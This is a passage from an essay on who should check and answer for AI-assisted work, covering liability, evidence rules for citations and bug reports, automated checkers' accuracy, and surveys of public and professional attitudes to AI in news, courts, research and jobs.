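Liability alone does not ensure that people take on only as much work as they can check, though defenders of responsibility rules can argue that it does. Their argument is plausible for a lawyer who runs their own practice and chooses the tool, the number of clients and when to file. The safety report also notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability. But liability has little effect on people who do not know the risk, and people often learn to be careful only after a scare. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a study of legal AI in India, includes a survey of 380 law students in which those who had already encountered fabricated citations reported checking more often. Liability also has no effect on an anonymous bug reporter.

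Institutions can instead ask for evidence. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that an author has to set out the support for each claim only once, but every reader of a badly supported paper has to reconstruct it. The kernel's demand for a working demonstration of a bug follows this logic. If the demonstration crashes the program, the maintainer knows within minutes that the report is worth examining, and a sender who cannot produce a demonstration cannot take the report further.

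Some new rules still require only a promise. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that Texas has proposed making people who sign court filings state that their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. Courts could also require the relevant passage from each case, with a link to the full opinion. Irons's volunteers caught as many errors with three well-chosen paragraphs as with the whole article, and did so faster. The paragraphs worked slightly less well for complicated answers, so a judge would still sometimes need the full opinion. A link alone is much weaker evidence, because some of the fabricated NeurIPS citations had working links.

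Software can do part of the checking, though it struggles with subtler errors. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, running as a multi-step agent, found 84.4% of them, but its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was 55%, which implies that roughly six in ten of its warnings were wrong. A lawyer could use it as a second check but could not safely assume that the passages it didn't flag were correct.

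AI review of code varies even more. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook bugs every time, but the detection rate for bugs that depended on knowledge of the particular business ranged from 0% to 100%. AI can also make checks that people skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals, and several noted that the AI reviewers had read the papers' code, which human reviewers seldom have time to do.

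Automated checking brings back automation bias if people treat the checker's result as their own judgment. Tools are safer when they fetch the evidence and leave the decision to the person. *Trusting the Tool* also cites research showing that people rely less on AI when they must decide before seeing its recommendation, which supports the Swiss funder's rule that reviewers form an opinion first.

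According to *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), human checking grows in step with the volume of work unless software can test whether the output is correct. The best remedy therefore depends on how much of the task software can test.

| Task | Most suitable remedy | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Bug reports | A demonstration that triggers the bug | Whether the bug is a security risk |
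| Mathematical proofs | A formal proof that software can check | Whether the formal statement is the theorem announced |
| Legal and scientific citations | Automatic search for each source, plus the relevant passage | Whether the source supports the claim |
| Code changes | Tests and AI review | Whether the change does what users need |
| Grant applications | A limit on numbers, such as the NIH's | Nearly everything |
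| Assessments of other people's work | A person reads the work and forms a view first | Nearly everything |

Liability helps in every row, but it is enough on its own only where the signer controls how much work they sign for. In the last two rows, no software test can show whether the output is right, so the only way to ensure real checking is to give each reader few enough documents to read properly.

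### Penalties without control

A penalty is fair only if the person had enough time and information to find the error and could have refused to sign. Most of the lawyers whom courts have fined over AI citations easily meet this test, because they could have looked up the cases and could have filed a shorter brief. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" therefore doesn't fit them. The Pennsylvania lawyer who signed without reading the cases also had control and chose not to use it. But the ICML authors who lost papers over a co-author's confidential review had no control over that review.

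Checking the work is harder for employees, because their employer can set the workload. Suppose a news site gives an editor 60 AI-drafted articles to approve in an eight-hour shift. Even without breaks, the editor has eight minutes for each, which is too little to fact-check an article on a city budget. If an invented quotation gets through, the publisher may dismiss the editor, whose name is on the approval, even though the publisher set the number of articles. The programme officers whom the NSF told to make the most of automated review tools could be in a similar position if a tool rejects a good proposal.

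Rules could prevent this by also naming whoever chose the tool and set the workload. The BBC already does this for its AI tools, and the English High Court has said it will look into the role of law firms' leaders. The person who signs should still answer for carelessness, but an employer who demands 60 approvals a day should have to explain to the forum how anyone could have checked them.

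## Which tasks the public and professionals want a human to answer for

Most of the rules on AI were written by the people who receive the work: editors, judges, funders and maintainers. Newspaper readers, defendants and most researchers had little say. Surveys give a rough idea of what rules these groups would want, but most surveys combine three questions that the rules treat separately: whether AI may do a task, whether a person must check the result, and whether a person must answer for it.

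Checking a piece of work and answering for it can be separate duties. *Aftonbladet*'s chatbot replies to readers before anyone has checked its answers, but the newspaper is still responsible for them. In the Pennsylvania trademark case, the law clerk was supposed to check the citations but never had to answer to the judge. Someone who tells a pollster that AI should not write the news may object to AI drafting it, or may only doubt that anyone would check the draft or correct a mistake.

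### Who should make the news

The *Generative AI and news report 2025*, from the Reuters Institute at Oxford University, comes closest to separating the first two questions. In June and July 2025, YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people online in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US). It found that 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI. The share rose to 21% with some human oversight, 43% if a human did most of the work with some help from AI, and 62% if a human journalist did everything.

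Adding a human overseer therefore raised the share of respondents who were comfortable by nine percentage points, and putting a human in charge of the work raised it by another 22. This is awkward for responsibility rules, many of which let AI do most of the work as long as a person checks it. The figures partly measure trust in news generally, since more than a third of respondents did not say they were comfortable even with news made entirely by people. But the gap between 21% and 62% is too large to be explained by general distrust of news.

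Many people may not believe that journalists check AI output. Only 33% of respondents thought journalists "always" or "often" do so before publishing it. The figure was 57% among people who strongly trust the news and 19% among those who strongly distrust it. Few respondents are likely to have seen inside a newsroom, so their answers show little about how much journalists check, but they do show that a promise of human review mostly reassures people who already trust the publisher.

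Comfort also varied by task. It was highest for correcting spelling and grammar (55%) and translating (53%), and lower for writing headlines (41%) and rewriting an article for different audiences (30%). Only 26% were comfortable with AI creating a realistic image when no photograph exists, and 19% with an artificial presenter or author. The public was almost as comfortable with AI translating as with AI correcting spelling and grammar, although translation is more likely to change a story's meaning. The Associated Press, which had Spanish-speaking staff edit its AI translations, was more cautious than its readers seem to be.

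### Decisions about people

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a July 2026 survey of 5,154 American adults from an online panel weighted to match the population. The researchers asked whether AI should make the final decision without supervision, assist a human, or not be used at all in hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. In each case, fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI make the final decision, and between 45% and 54% wanted no AI involved. AI assistance was acceptable to 34% for hiring and 26% for parole.

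About three-quarters also wanted employers, companies and schools to disclose when AI evaluates people or makes decisions about customers, and fewer than 6% disagreed. People who want this disclosure would presumably want it from courts too, but the English judicial guidance does not generally require judges to disclose their use of AI.

Experiments on courts have had similar results. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, asked 264 people to rate the fairness of legal decisions by a human, an AI, or both together. Full automation made decisions seem less fair, and the researchers concluded that combining the two might preserve trust. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2024 American study by Kim and Peng, which found that people generally preferred human judges. In that study, members of racial and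 ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority population did.

The Harris Poll's *Americans' Verdict* found that nearly half of Americans would prefer an AI judge to a human one, which seems to contradict all this. Part of the difference is probably that Harris asked people to choose between an AI judge and a human one, while the Rutgers researchers also let them choose a human who uses AI. Eight in ten of Harris's respondents thought the courts were biased, so many may have been rejecting the judges they expected to face. Kim and Peng's finding on minorities is also consistent with people wanting a human judge mainly if they expect that judge to treat them fairly.

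People can also accept AI help without thinking AI is fair. For *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), researchers asked members of the public whether the benefits of AI outweigh the risks in legal consultation and in mediation. The answers averaged 3.29 and 3.28 on a five-point scale, slightly towards agreement. When asked whether AI recommendations are trustworthy, fair and unbiased, people averaged 2.92, slightly towards disagreement.

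Judges often lack the preparation to check AI output. In a survey reported in LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026), 45.5% said their court administration had provided no training on AI. Of those who remembered being offered training, 73.8% had taken it.

### What researchers accept

In 2025 *Nature* asked about 5,000 academics around the world which uses of AI in a series of scenarios were acceptable and which needed disclosure. The World Economic Forum's *Should AI write research papers?* reports that some 90% accepted using AI to edit or translate a paper. Using it to write all or part of one was acceptable to 65%, while about a third thought that unethical. Only 8% said they had done so. Library Learning Space (2025) quotes *Nature*'s finding that academics who had used AI to prepare manuscripts often did not disclose it, which fits the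 low disclosure rates at JAMA and the BMJ.

The 65% is hard to compare with any journal's rule because "all or part" covers both researchers who would let AI draft the methods section and those who would let it write everything. The figure also doesn't show whether respondents assumed that the authors would check the text and answer for it, though most of them probably did, since the authors' names would be on the paper.

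Researchers are less settled about peer review. IOP Publishing's *AI and peer review 2025* (2025) reports that 41% of physical scientists expected generative AI to have a positive effect on reviewing, up from 29% a year earlier, and that fewer were neutral. The 2025 sample was much smaller and drawn from a different population, so the rise may not be real. Many of the reviewers ICML surveyed did not want AI used on their own papers, but AI use among reviewers is common, so some researchers probably use it to review other people's papers while objecting to its use on their own.

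In early 2025 the publisher Wiley surveyed nearly 5,000 researchers in more than 70 countries. According to Library Learning Space, the results suggested that using AI for manuscripts, grant applications and peer review would become widely accepted within two years. Those two years are almost over, and the DFG has loosened its rules for reviewers, while the NIH and the JAMA Network have tightened theirs for applicants and authors.

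### What workers want to keep

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on professionals. Between January and May 2025, the researchers surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations, who rated 844 computer-based tasks from their own jobs. For each task, the workers first imagined an AI that could do it completely and rated, from 1 to 5, "how much do you want it to do it for you?" They then rated how much collaboration with the AI they would need to complete the task effectively, from none (H1) to essential (H5).

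Workers' average rating favoured automation for 46.1% of the tasks. Their most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, the average rating favoured automation for only 17.1% of tasks, and several workers there said they would welcome help with scheduling or research but not with creating content.

A panel of 52 AI experts rated the same tasks. Workers and experts agreed on the level of human involvement for 26.9% of tasks. For 47.5%, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. Editors were the only occupation in which workers mostly chose the highest level. The experts put only mathematicians and aerospace engineers at that level, and placed computer programmers mostly at H1, where AI handles a task alone.

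The experts' view of mathematicians was out of date within 18 months, after AI systems settled several famous open problems. Thousands of mathematicians still signed the Leiden Declaration, which demands human authorship, so their reasons cannot rest entirely on what AI is unable to do. The Linux kernel requires a person to understand and sign for a patch even if AI can write it alone.

These ratings do not measure who workers think should answer for a task. The second question asked how much collaboration a task *needs*, which depends partly on what AI can do, though Shao and colleagues treat the answers as what workers want. A credit analyst could rate a task H2, meaning it needs minimal human input, and still expect to defend the result to the bank.

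### Would better AI change people's minds?

People may resist AI because they doubt its competence, in which case their objections should fade as it improves. Simon Friis and James Riley tested this in a working paper published in October 2025, summarised in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. They collected 23,570 ratings of a sample of 940 occupations from 2,357 American adults, according to the abstract reprinted in the blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). Participants rated each occupation twice, first with AI as it was and then with an AI that outperformed humans at a lower cost.

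The share of occupations the public would automate rose from 30% to 58% with better AI. People still opposed automating a small group, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, however good the AI was. Friis and Riley attribute this to moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI in these jobs is wrong whatever the benefits. These jobs tend to involve caregiving, emotional labour, public speaking or spiritual leadership, which matter little in checking a reference or drafting a court summary. Many other occupations fall outside this group, yet the public would not automate them even with better AI, so competence and repugnance do not fully explain the opposition.

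In practice, attitudes have barely followed AI's progress. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in summer 2026, but confidence that AI would act in the public interest stayed at 46%. Confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, although both had access to the same models. In the Reuters Institute survey, comfort with AI in most newsroom tasks hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, while comfort with news made entirely by humans rose by four points.

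The competence explanation could still be right if people have not noticed the improvement. The Rutgers respondents got 48% right when asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and daily users got 49%. Using a chatbot apparently teaches people little about how AI works. But if people do not notice when models improve, institutions cannot expect better models alone to win over the public.

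### Decisions owed to a person

Some people may believe that certain decisions belong to a person, however accurate AI might be. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) supports this in part. In one experiment, 302 people considered AI either for checking that others follow moral rules or for making moral decisions. The average preference for AI was 46.9 for checking and 34.5 for deciding, though answers within each group varied widely. When asked why, 52% of those considering moral decisions said that such situations are too emotional, subjective or complex to handle without humans, compared with 33% of those considering checking.

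People who call a task "too complex" for AI could still be doubting its competence. Judging is a cleaner test, because people disagree about what a good judge does. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o applied precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had in the same experiment, whereas sympathy influenced the federal judges.

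The model did better on this test by the law's standard. A defendant who still prefers the human judge may be hoping for the response that Posner and Saran treat as an error. A more accurate model would be no improvement for that defendant, but it would be for someone who thinks a judge's sympathies are a source of bias, as many of Harris's respondents might.

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports two studies of attitudes to four uses of AI. Most participants did not oppose these uses, but most of those who did said they would still object even if AI proved beneficial. This is compatible with Friis and Riley's results, since a minority can object to AI whatever its benefits while the majority would accept it if it improved. The researchers also found that one general attitude, which they call AI moralization, best explained people's views. If this is right, a person's answer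 about AI judges mostly reflects how they feel about AI in general, and it would be a mistake to base a rule for courts on it.

It also makes people's stated reasons less reliable, since the researchers think that intuition comes first and reasoning later. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues studied the reasoning behind such judgements in *Why (Not) Use AI?*. Shao and colleagues analysed recorded interviews with workers and found that 28% expressed fears or negative feelings about AI. Of those, 45% mentioned its accuracy or reliability, though some may have named accuracy because it is the easiest objection to defend.

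### Jobs, status and blame

Workers also have an interest in keeping tasks for humans. Among the worried workers in those interviews, 23% feared for their jobs. *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey of workers in four countries, found that 40% of white-collar workers were concerned that AI would replace them, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. Almost all the people who write rules on AI are white-collar workers.

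Fear of losing work probably explains much of the demand for humans in newsrooms, where unions negotiate over AI, but less of it elsewhere. Peer reviewers are mostly unpaid, so banning AI from reviewing does little to protect their income, and federal district judges hold office for life. Members of the public who wanted AI kept out of parole decisions were not protecting their own jobs. Status may be a better explanation, since mathematicians and authors have reputations that depend on having done the work themselves. In the Stanford data, workers also wanted less automation for tasks they enjoyed. Enjoyment was linked to that preference slightly more strongly than fear of losing a job was, though both links were weak.

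The remaining explanation is that people want someone to blame. Accountability rules depend on this explanation most, but it has the least evidence. The Rutgers researchers asked who should make a decision, the Reuters Institute asked who should make the news and whether anyone checks it, and Friis and Riley asked which jobs AI should do. None asked who should face the consequences of a mistake.

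Being able to blame someone may not be the main reason people want a human. People still prefer human judges, and many authors want human reviewers, even though judges and anonymous reviewers are hard to punish. But litigants can appeal and authors can complain to an editor, so someone still has to respond.

### How the answers compare with the rules

| Task | What people say | What the rules do | Comparison |
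|---|---|---|---|
| Editing or translating a research paper | 90% of researchers accept it | Usually allowed, sometimes with a declaration | Agree |
| Writing a research paper | 65% of researchers accept AI writing all or part | Many journals allow drafting if authors declare it and answer for it | Broadly agree |
| Writing a grant application | Researchers expected AI use to be widely accepted by early 2027 | UKRI allows substantial help; the NIH refuses applications that AI substantially developed | NIH stricter |
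| Creating realistic news images | 26% of the public are comfortable | AP and Reuters forbid it | Agree |
| Drafting news that a person checks | 21% of the public are comfortable | Bloomberg and Axios forbid AI drafts; EU law requires no label after proper review | EU law looser |
| Making the final decision in a case | Fewer than 10% would let AI decide parole alone | English and US guidance leaves decisions to judges | Agree |
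| Helping with that decision | 26% accept it for parole | English judges may use AI summaries | Guidance looser |

Institutions and the public agree most about the extremes, such as using AI to fix grammar or to decide a case without a human. They differ over work that AI does and a person checks. Institutions consider the check enough for many such tasks, but much of the public either disagrees or does not believe the check happens.

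The gap between what the rules assume and what the public expects is clearest in the European labelling exception, which relies on checks that most of the public do not expect journalists to make regularly. Publishers could narrow that gap without a new law by telling readers what their review involved. The comparison for courts is rougher, because parole boards are not courts and an AI that summarises a file assists less than one that recommends an outcome.

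These surveys do not cover several of the strictest rules. They do not show whether readers of a medical journal mind if AI drafted a surgeon's letter from the surgeon's own notes, whether taxpayers care that a funded hypothesis came from a model, or whether software users want a human name on each patch or only software that works. The people writing these rules have had to guess what these groups want, or have not thought it necessary to ask.

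### The experiment that is missing

A researcher could tell these explanations apart by describing the same decision to participants, such as whether to grant parole, and changing one detail at a time. If people care about competence, support for AI should rise when they learn that it makes fewer mistakes than the parole board. If people want to protect jobs, opposition should be strongest among parole officers, and it should shrink when participants learn that no officer will be dismissed.

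Separating the effect of a human decision from the effect of having someone to blame is harder, because adding a human judge to an AI, as Demir and colleagues did, provides both. An experiment could have one group read about an official who studies the file and decides but is immune from any penalty. Another group could read about an official who signs the AI's decision without reading it and loses their job if it proves wrong. People who believe they are owed a human decision should prefer the first official, and those who want someone to blame the second.

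A strong public preference for an official who signs AI decisions without reading them would be uncomfortable for institutions. They could satisfy the public with little effort by attaching a name to every AI decision, without improving the decisions. The person named would be in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for errors they had little control over.
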